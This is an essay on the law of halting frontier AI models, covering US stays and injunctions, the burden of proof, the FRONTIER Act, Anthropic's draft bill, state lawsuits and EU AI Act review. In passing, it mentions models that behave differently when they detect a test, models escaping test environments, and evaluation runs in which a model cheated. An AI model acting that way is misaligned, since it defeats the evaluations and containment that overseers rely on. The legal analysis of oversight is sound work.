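In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a man from Cameroon asked a court to delay his deportation while it considered his appeal. The Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to such a stay and that an applicant must make a strong showing that he is likely to win. His likelihood of winning and the irreparable harm he would suffer without a stay matter most. The other two factors, harm to others and the public interest, merge when the government is the opponent.

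Preliminary injunctions have a similar test, which the Supreme Court tightened in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure whales. Lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm, but the Court held that such harm must be likely. It also ruled that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales, even if that harm was certain.

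The developer's chance of winning differs from the chance that its halted model is safe. On the stipulated evidence, the model is 70% likely to be safe. But if a reasonable official could find a 30% chance of danger significant, the developer will probably lose the case and should not get a stay. Its best arguments at this stage are often about statutory power or procedure, because a judge can assess them quickly without resolving the scientific dispute.

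The developer must also show that money could not repair its losses. Courts usually say that lost income is not irreparable, but many make an exception when the government's legal immunity would prevent the company from recovering it. Permanently losing customers to a rival is another strong example of irreparable harm. The judge must then weigh these losses against the risk to the public. In April, the D.C. Circuit gave little weight to Anthropic's financial harm when military operations were at stake.

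The break-even formula may explain why interim relief is difficult to get. If a halt during the lawsuit would cost the developer only $20 million, the break-even probability falls from 9% to about 2%, because a release could still cause the full $1 billion of harm. This reasoning is strongest if the developer plans to publish the weights, because a developer that offers the model only through its own servers can withdraw access when new evidence appears. If this reduced the likely harm to $200 million, the break-even probability would return to about 9%.

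Section 705 of the APA lets a judge attach conditions when postponing an order, and limits the postponement to what is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The judge could, for example, let the developer sell the model to businesses whose identity it has checked but forbid it to publish the weights. A developer that proposes such conditions gives the judge an option between a complete halt and an unrestricted release.

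A customer can ask for interim relief too, but it may get less. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. An injunction for a customer such as Legion LegalTech might therefore restore only that customer's access to a model. Hickman and colleagues point out that the Court did not restrict the power to set aside agency action under the APA. Using that power benefits everyone the action affects, but it is no help against an export restriction.

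A developer that wins interim relief in a trial court may not keep it. Hickman and colleagues report that by the summer of 2025, trial judges had issued 197 preliminary injunctions in disputes over the second Trump administration's actions. The Supreme Court had decided 25 of the administration's emergency requests to lift or limit such orders, and the administration had succeeded in 20. These cases mostly concerned immigration, dismissals of officials and government staffing, so they are only a rough guide to a dispute over a model. But they suggest that a developer should not plan a release around a trial judge's injunction.

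### What a developer can prove after the decision

A request for interim relief is a partial exception to the rule that confines the judge to the administrative record. The record will not show how the order has affected the developer since it was issued, so the developer can submit sworn statements from its finance staff and customers. To show that a stay would be safe, it can also describe how it monitors users. The judge may use this evidence to balance the harms, but not to decide whether the agency's finding was reasonable.

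Some statutes also let a court send a case back for new evidence. Under the securities laws that applied in *Steadman*, a party can ask the appeals court to order the SEC to hear additional evidence, but must show that the evidence is material and that there were reasonable grounds for not presenting it earlier. An AI statute could copy this provision, which would help a developer whose larger study finished a week after the order. Without such a provision, the developer would have to ask the agency to reconsider.

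A developer that asks the agency to lift a halt arguably becomes the proponent of the new order, which can shift the burden of proof to the developer. An agency could then win the original halt on limited evidence and refuse to lift it because the developer had not proved safety. Congress could prevent this by making every halt expire after, say, 90 days unless the agency proves its case again. This would also give the agency a reason to keep testing.

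### Should developers have to prove safety?

The strongest argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. A developer knows what its internal tests found and which requests its safeguards block, while government testers may have only a few weeks with the finished model. Courts apply a similar principle in ordinary litigation. In *Campbell v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court said that fairness does not normally require one side to prove facts that only its opponent knows.

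The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. If the agency must prove danger, a developer can protect itself by not testing for dangerous capabilities, because the agency then has less evidence. If the developer must prove safety, it has to pay for tests before it can sell the model. Agency delays also matter because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. OSHA took nine years to restore its benzene limit, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) an appeals court threw out most of an asbestos ban that the EPA had spent about ten years preparing.

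Opponents reply that nobody can prove a model safe. A developer can show that a model fails to help with a thousand dangerous requests, but someone may write a new one tomorrow. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results may not be reassuring. Chief Justice Burger wrote in the benzene case that "perfect safety is a chimera". Requiring near-certainty could therefore amount to a ban, and officials could refuse any model by saying they remained unconvinced.

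This objection is strong against a general duty to prove safety, but much weaker against a duty to prove something specific. The operator of Oyster Creek had to show that its measurements would detect corrosion in time, and it did. A developer might be able to show, for example, that its model gives novices no more help with a listed set of laboratory steps than a search engine does. Deciding which dangers to list is harder, because the worst one may be one nobody has thought of.

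The cost of proof could also protect the largest companies from competition. A laboratory trial costs roughly the same whether a developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so a small company pays far more per customer. Large developers may also persuade the agency to adopt their own tests as the standard. Developers of open models are at a further disadvantage because they can't rely on monitoring to show that a model is safe. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting smaller models or paying for the trials, although an exempt model could still be dangerous.

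Regulators may also be too cautious more often than too lenient. The public will blame an agency for approving a model that somebody uses in an attack, but nobody will know which patients the agency failed by delaying a model that would have helped to find a new antibiotic. An agency that can refuse a licence whenever it has doubts therefore has strong reasons to refuse too often, and courts that defer to it will rarely correct the error.

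Congress could split the burden of proof. The developer would have the burden of production, so it would have to hand over its test results, explain its safeguards and report any serious failures. A developer that withheld its results would lose by default. The agency would have the burden of persuasion, but it would have to prove only a significant risk, not probable harm. This would give the agency the information it needs without requiring anyone to prove that a model is harmless. It would also suit a rule that presumes a model is dangerous if it was trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, unless the developer shows otherwise. The EU AI Act uses a similar presumption to identify models with systemic risk.

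The split works less well if the agency has few scientists, because even a complete set of the developer's results is of little use to officials who cannot interpret them. In that case, full licensing looks more attractive for the small number of models whose weights the developer intends to publish, because the agency could not stop them after release. Mistakes are easier to correct for models that stay on the developer's servers, so the case for making the agency prove a significant risk is stronger for them. Any AI bill before Congress that does not assign the burden of proof would leave it to section 556(d) or the courts.

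## Whether an agency or a judge should order a model stopped

Congress has to assign the burden of proof and also decide who can order a developer to stop. It could let an agency issue the order and let a court review it afterwards, usually with deference. Or it could make the agency persuade a judge, who would find the facts herself and issue the order.

The US Labor Department can stop some dangerous work itself but needs a judge's order to stop other work. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger orders workers out of the affected area at once, and the mine's operator can contest the order later. An OSHA inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can warn the employer and the workers, but the department must ask a federal judge to stop the work. The main proposals for frontier AI divide in the same way, with some letting an agency order a model stopped and others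 requiring it to ask a judge.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process has four stages:

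1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. The order expires after 45 days.
2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing within the department, where the Secretary must justify the order.
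4. Only the federal trial court in Washington can then review the order, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

The summary names the courts but doesn't give a standard of review. When a statute doesn't set one, judges apply the ordinary APA tests, so a court hearing a developer's challenge would give the agency the deference described in *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Secretary to give the factual basis and principal reasons for the written finding. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the department must also apply them to the model and attach the results. Because this duty applies only when such methods have been published, officials have a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

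The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because this definition applies to the risk rather than the attack, the model in the biological-weapon case could qualify even if nobody was planning to use it. The developer would object that almost every risk is present in this sense, so "imminent" would exclude very little. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which reading is correct.

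The underlying risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For weapons, the model must provide help that is not publicly available. The forty-person study suits this test well because it compared the model with a search engine. The bill also excludes information that people can find elsewhere, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not use that exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers, though it might still argue that the rival's help is "publicly available".

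Section 8 would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export letter unlawfully bypassed it. The Commerce Department would have replied that it was acting on a different ground, export control.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent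 would therefore fall within the FRONTIER Act, which covers chemical weapons, but apparently outside Anthropic's draft.

Under the draft, Commerce officials could not stop a model themselves, even after concluding that it posed an imminent risk. They would have to ask a judge of the federal trial court in Washington, according to Business Today. The draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from halting a model. This bar looks wider than the FRONTIER Act's because it does not seem to depend on the official's reasons for acting.

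The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would require the department to license the evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, they would only have to register, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates disagreed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it set no standards for evaluators and made a model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of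 the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". It did not promise to change the requirement to go to court. The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

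Anthropic's public position on who should be able to order a model stopped has varied. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that around the time Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, Amodei, its chief executive, wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw models, much as aviation officials can refuse to certify an aircraft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) treats the company's October draft bill as the legislative form of that framework, but the draft gives the decision to a judge.

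On November 30 Amodei published a further outline. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. States could set stricter rules than the federal government, and a developer that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. Neither InfoCom nor Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports whether officials could block a model without a judge's approval.

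### What Congress may do next

The FRONTIER Act will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers begins. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in much the same areas as Anthropic's draft. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the version Trahan summarized on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand.

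Senators have proposed several approaches:

- Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- A 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Energy Department.
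- Bernie Sanders, with Representative Greg Casar, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under a ban, Congress itself would make the judgment about danger, and officials and judges would decide only whether a particular system fell within the definition.

### The biological-weapon case under each design

Suppose the agency finishes the forty-person study on a Monday, and the developer plans to release its model on Friday.

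Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could serve a provisional order on Tuesday that took effect at once, and the developer would have to cancel the release. If a final order followed on the last day of the provisional one, the model could stay off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. The developer could submit its larger study at the departmental hearing. If it lost there and went to court, the judge would ask whether the Secretary's conclusion was reasonable. A well-explained order based on the forty-person study would probably survive.

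Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would petition a federal court for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one within hours, sometimes before the developer has replied. An order made without notice to the developer lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. After that, the agency would need a preliminary injunction to keep the model off the market until trial.

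*Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) made it harder for agencies to get such injunctions. Starbucks had dismissed workers who were trying to unionize, and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) asked a judge to order the company to take them back while the board's own case continued. Lower courts had asked only whether the board had reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that the board had to meet the same test as any other party, which includes showing that it was likely to win, because Congress had not clearly told judges to use a lighter one. It warned that the lighter test amounted to deferring to the board's preliminary view. Unless an AI statute set a lower standard, the agency would have to persuade the judge that its evidence was strong, not merely that a reasonable official could rely on it.

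The evidence would also differ, because the judge in the petition case would not be limited to an administrative record. She could probably admit the agency's report on its study under a rule that covers official investigations, but she would decide how much weight to give it. The developer's lawyers could question the scientists who ran the study and ask for the officials' emails. The agency could demand the developer's internal test results and question its engineers under oath. If the developer's larger study finished during the case, both sides could use it.

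If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, the agency would lose and the developer could release the model. The public would then bear the uncertainty, most of which would fall on the developer under the FRONTIER Act. The petition design would still involve some deference, because appeals courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. A single judge's reading of the forty-person study would therefore be hard to overturn.

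### *Jarkesy* and penalties

An agency that can order a model stopped also needs a way to punish a developer that disobeys. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits who can impose that punishment.

George Jarkesy ran two hedge funds that raised about $24 million. The SEC accused him of misleading investors about the funds' investment strategies, auditor, broker, and value. It brought the case before one of its own administrative judges instead of suing in court, as Congress had allowed since 2010. The SEC ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty. On appeal, a court would normally have accepted the SEC's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

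The Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that this process violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law". Chief Justice Roberts gave most weight to the remedy, because law courts, with juries, traditionally imposed payments meant to punish or deter. The claim also resembled fraud, which people have long been able to sue over. *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977) had let OSHA fine employers without a jury, but Roberts distinguished it because it concerned workplace duties that Congress had created and the common law did not recognise. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision threatened the powers of more than two dozen agencies that impose penalties themselves.

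When *Jarkesy* applies, the government must prove its case to a jury, and the jurors owe the agency's findings no deference. The judge then sets the amount of the penalty, as the Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987).

Some AI violations resemble Jarkesy's. A penalty for publishing false test results to reassure customers would look much like a penalty for fraud. A penalty for failing to file a safety framework looks more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*, because no common-law rule required such a filing. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the question. For example, the Attorney General would sue in court over breaches of the independent evaluation duties, for up to $1 million per violation per day.

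*Jarkesy* does not stop an agency from issuing a halt order. Courts have traditionally treated orders to stop doing something as equitable, so judges decide them without juries. The same is true of an injunction under Anthropic's draft. But if the government sued for an injunction and a penalty together, a jury would normally decide the facts common to both, which could include whether the model was dangerous.

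The line is less clear when a developer ignores an agency's order. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, so a developer that defied a provisional order for all 45 days could owe $450 million. A jury could decide whether the developer had kept the model running. The government would argue that the jury could not decide whether the order was justified, because section 8 sends such challenges to one court. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) supports that argument. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of meat sellers who had broken wartime price limits, even though the trial court could not consider whether the limits were valid, because Congress had assigned that question to a separate court. However, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Court said that a trial court in an enforcement case must normally judge an agency's reading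 of a statute for itself, unless Congress expressly rules this out. A drafter who wants a halt order to be final in penalty cases needs to say so in the statute.

### Speed against independence

The best argument for letting an agency order a model stopped is that a court may act too late. A developer can publish its model's weights in minutes, and a judge who has never seen a biosecurity case would have to understand the forty-person study before she could block the release. The agency's scientists would already know the study. An agency can also adjust its order as testing continues, for example by allowing access for known customers, without returning to court each time.

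Supporters of requiring the agency to petition a judge reply that judges routinely grant emergency orders. They argue that the judge needs only enough evidence to stop the release until both sides can be heard, and does not have to settle the science first. They also point out that urgency can justify the first few days of a halt but not the next four months.

Another advantage of petitions is that officials must show their evidence before the model stops. An official who can halt a model may do so because a competitor complained or the developer criticised the government. Deference and the presumption of regularity then make the real reason hard to find. In June, a petition would have had to include the written details that Anthropic said were missing from the Commerce Department's letter, at least in a sealed version for the judge.

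Critics of Anthropic's draft argue that the same obstacles would delay the government in a real emergency. Officials might hesitate to file because losing in public would be embarrassing. If they filed and lost, the model would go on sale with what looked like a judge's approval. An administration that expected to lose in court could also go back to informal pressure, telephoning a developer to ask it to hold back a model, and no judge would see the request.

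Letting an agency stop a model briefly and requiring a judge's order to extend the stop seems better than leaving the whole decision to either one. Federal law already takes this approach to suspect food. The FDA can detain it without a judge's approval for up to 20 days, or 30 if it needs the time to bring a court case, and must then release the food or go to court. An AI statute could likewise let the Secretary halt a model for, say, 14 days and require a court petition to keep it off the market any longer. The agency would have to prove a significant risk rather than probable harm, and the judge could appoint an expert to help assess the tests. This would protect the public while speed matters and end deference to the agency's factual findings soon afterwards.

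Fourteen days is probably too short for a new laboratory trial, so the agency would often go to court with weak evidence. Congress could reasonably allow a longer first order for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody could recall them afterwards.

### State attorneys general

California, New York and Illinois have not given any agency the power to halt a frontier model. Their attorneys general enforce the states' frontier AI laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively) by suing, so a state official's view of the developer's conduct is only one side's argument in court. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a large developer fails to report a critical incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

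These suits mostly concern whether a developer kept its promises and filed its reports. A developer that accurately reported that its model was dangerous could still comply with California's SB 53. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a judge would have had to decide what was unreasonable. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act much closer to SB 53.

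*Jarkesy* does not require juries in these cases when they stay in state court, because the Seventh Amendment binds only federal courts. State constitutions have their own jury rights. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a judge, not a jury, decides government suits for penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law, reasoning that the law was mainly equitable. Whether that reasoning covers SB 53 penalties is an open question.

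Certification could also affect these cases. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, originally offered developers certified by an approved private body some protection against private damages claims over injuries or property damage. That protection would not have created a presumption that the model was safe when the attorney general sued under SB 53, and SB 53 contains no such presumption. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect licensed evaluators, whom people harmed by a catastrophe could sue only for wilful misconduct, proved by clear and convincing evidence.

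In October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to Governor Newsom about strengthening California's laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that Anthropic's letter of October 15 proposed a state version of its federal draft. Independent evaluators would report risks to the attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model's release, internal use or further development if there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying their auditors directly, which would partly address Bullock's concern about cheap audits.

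OpenAI's October 20 recommendations supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but not court orders to block risky models. A shutdown control makes it possible to switch a model off but does not determine who may require that. If the developer alone decides, there is no official finding for a court to review. Anthropic agreed that leading developers should be able to shut down their models quickly, but warned that a law covering only shutdowns could give false comfort.

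Some states are asking judges to restrict AI development under general consumer law. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure they follow human values.

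### A freeze without a regulator's finding

On November 12, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze development of the most advanced models. Their complaint names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. By the following day no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

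The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions against unlawful or unfair business practices. The practices they object to include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and the pursuit of superintelligence. They also allege a public nuisance. Much of their evidence consists of warnings from the companies' own executives that AI could cause a catastrophe, and of incidents in which models escaped test environments.

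No agency has found any of these models too dangerous to develop, so the judge would have no official finding to defer to. She would have to decide from the parties' evidence whether a whole field of research was unlawful. According to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*, the groups want work to stop until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. That would reverse the usual rule, under which a plaintiff must prove its case.

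The groups must first show that they can sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023) that an organisation can meet this test if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission. The four groups' claim that they must devote resources to near-daily AI crises appears to follow that decision.

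The groups' larger difficulty is that California judges may refuse an injunction that would make them do a regulator's work. A freeze would require a judge to define which training runs count as frontier development, inspect the companies and decide when the danger had passed. The companies will say this is a task for lawmakers. The groups can reply that Congress has not acted and that the companies themselves describe the danger as extreme. Even so, lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that such suits could succeed. A narrower order, such as one requiring a company to contain its test agents after a documented escape, would be easier to defend because the judge could check compliance against a specific incident.

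## How EU courts review the Commission's findings on AI models

The European Union already has the kind of law that the biological-weapon order assumes. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can test a general-purpose model, demand stronger safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. A developer that objects can sue in the General Court in Luxembourg and then appeal, on points of law only, to the Court of Justice. The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*).

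### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission's concerns include biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

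The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways for a model to enter this category. Either it has "high impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission designates it as equivalent to such a model. The Act presumes high impact capabilities if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops.

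Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. The developer can attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is still classified as presenting systemic risks.

Under the European Commission's (2025) non-binding guidelines, the developer must produce evidence that "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's size, architecture and training data. Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and let it respond. The strict duties apply in the meantime.

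If the developer in the biological-weapon case had used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its two main arguments would probably not help it avoid classification. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the category, because it regards them as managing a risk that still exists. The developer's larger study tests whether the model helps novices with pathogens, but the classification depends on how the model compares with the most advanced ones. A company whose model only just passed 10²⁵ operations and scored well below the most advanced models would have a much better case.

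No EU court appears to have interpreted this part of the AI Act yet, but the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, contains almost the same wording. It presumes that platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" and lets them present sufficiently substantiated arguments to the contrary. ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, not an entrenched platform. The General Court rejected these arguments in July 2024 and upheld the Commission's designation. Companies can rebut the presumption, as Apple did for iMessage earlier that year, when the Commission accepted its arguments after a market investigation.

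The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start should go to court instead, because the deadline for suing is two months and ten days, which expires before it can ask for a reassessment.

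What counts as systemic risk may change during a dispute. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category. The guidelines support this point, since the Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. But the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

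### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission's other powers have different conditions, and the most severe measure has one of the vaguest.

| Power | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Require safeguards against systemic risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" |
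| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Impose interim measures before opening a case | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fine a developer (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or failure to comply with a request |

Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may ask for the model's weights and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal how officials are testing the model. A developer can object that an expert is not independent, and the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in the previous 12 months.

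The Commission's power to access and test AI models weakens the objection that a developer knows its model better than the regulator does. If the Commission had enough skilled staff to use this power, an EU court would be reviewing tests that officials had run on the model itself.

Under Article 93, the Commission must evaluate a model under Article 92 before it can demand safeguards against a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation or a serious concern. A developer would argue that the Commission cannot remove a model on less evidence than it needs to require a filter. The EU law principle of proportionality supports this argument because it forbids measures that go further than necessary. The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's own commitments legally binding.

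The Commission's power to order interim measures may be open to challenge. The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on an initial finding that the developer has broken the Act, but the Act's article on measures does not mention interim measures. The Act only requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and an implementing regulation cannot add to the law it implements. The Commission could rely on *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to take urgent interim measures in competition cases. Judges would decide this question for themselves because it concerns the limits of the Commission's powers.

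### Manifest error

When the Commission has decided a complex technical question, EU judges ask whether it made a manifest error, meaning a mistake plain enough to make its conclusion implausible. They do not replace its view with their own, but they do check the evidence behind it, and that check can be strict.

The Court of Justice described how EU courts should review the Commission's findings in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). Tetra Laval, which dominated the market for drinks cartons, had bought Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the deal in 2001 because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to push customers who were switching to plastic into buying Sidel's machines. The lower court annulled the prohibition, and the Commission argued on appeal that the judges had gone beyond checking for manifest errors.

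The Court of Justice disagreed and held that judges must establish whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusion. It added that evidence quality matters especially in a forecast, because the chains of cause and effect are hard to see. The Commission also lost because it had refused to consider Tetra Laval's promises about its future conduct.

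This reasoning is almost the opposite of that in *Baltimore Gas*, in which the US Supreme Court treated prediction as a reason for more deference. To prohibit a merger, the Commission must show that harm to competition is more likely than not, as the Court of Justice confirmed in a 2023 case about British mobile networks. When public health is at stake, however, the Commission can act on much less proof.

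The leading example is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave pigs and poultry low doses of virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic, to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU banned this use, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health. Officials relied instead on other evidence, including a Danish experiment in which resistance passed between bacteria in live rats.

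Pfizer argued that the science did not justify a ban. The lower EU court, now called the General Court, upheld it under the precautionary principle, which lets authorities protect health before science has shown that a risk is real or how serious it is. It set several limits on the principle:

- Authorities cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". The best scientific evidence available must support their concern, even if it does not settle the matter.
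- Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow.
- Authorities can reject their scientific committee's advice, but must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.
- Authorities cannot demand zero risk, because no product could meet that standard.

Pfizer lost because the institutions had given scientific reasons for departing from the committee's conclusion. The requirement to give such reasons would matter a great deal under the AI Act. If the Commission's scientific panel advised that a model was safe, the Commission could not restrict it merely by stating that it was still concerned.

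The Commission sometimes loses technical cases. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The Commission refused because its expert group thought a European microscope was an adequate substitute. The Court of Justice ruled the decision invalid, partly because the group's members lacked the knowledge of chemistry, biology and geography needed to judge how the university would use the instrument. An AI Office that relied on software engineers to assess the forty-person study could lose for the same reason.

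In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer. The scientific committee had calculated how much of the lungs the powder would fill using the density of single particles, but the particles form clumps, which are less dense and take up more room. That omission was enough for the court to annul the classification without deciding whether the powder causes cancer. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals in 2025. A Commission finding based on an AI evaluation could be annulled for the same reason if officials ignored how the scoring of runs in which the model cheated affected the result.

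*Pfizer* probably fits the AI Act better than *Tetra Laval* when the danger is a pathogen, because the Act aims to protect health and the Commission needs only a serious and substantiated concern. Developers will rely more on *Tetra Laval* when the feared harm is economic or social. The courts check the Commission's evidence under both judgments.

### Full review of fines

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the limit is €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents the Commission relied on, but not normally the Commission's internal documents.

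The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them as they think appropriate. They can also consider evidence that the Commission never saw. The risk of an increase is small, but in 2007 the lower court slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF.

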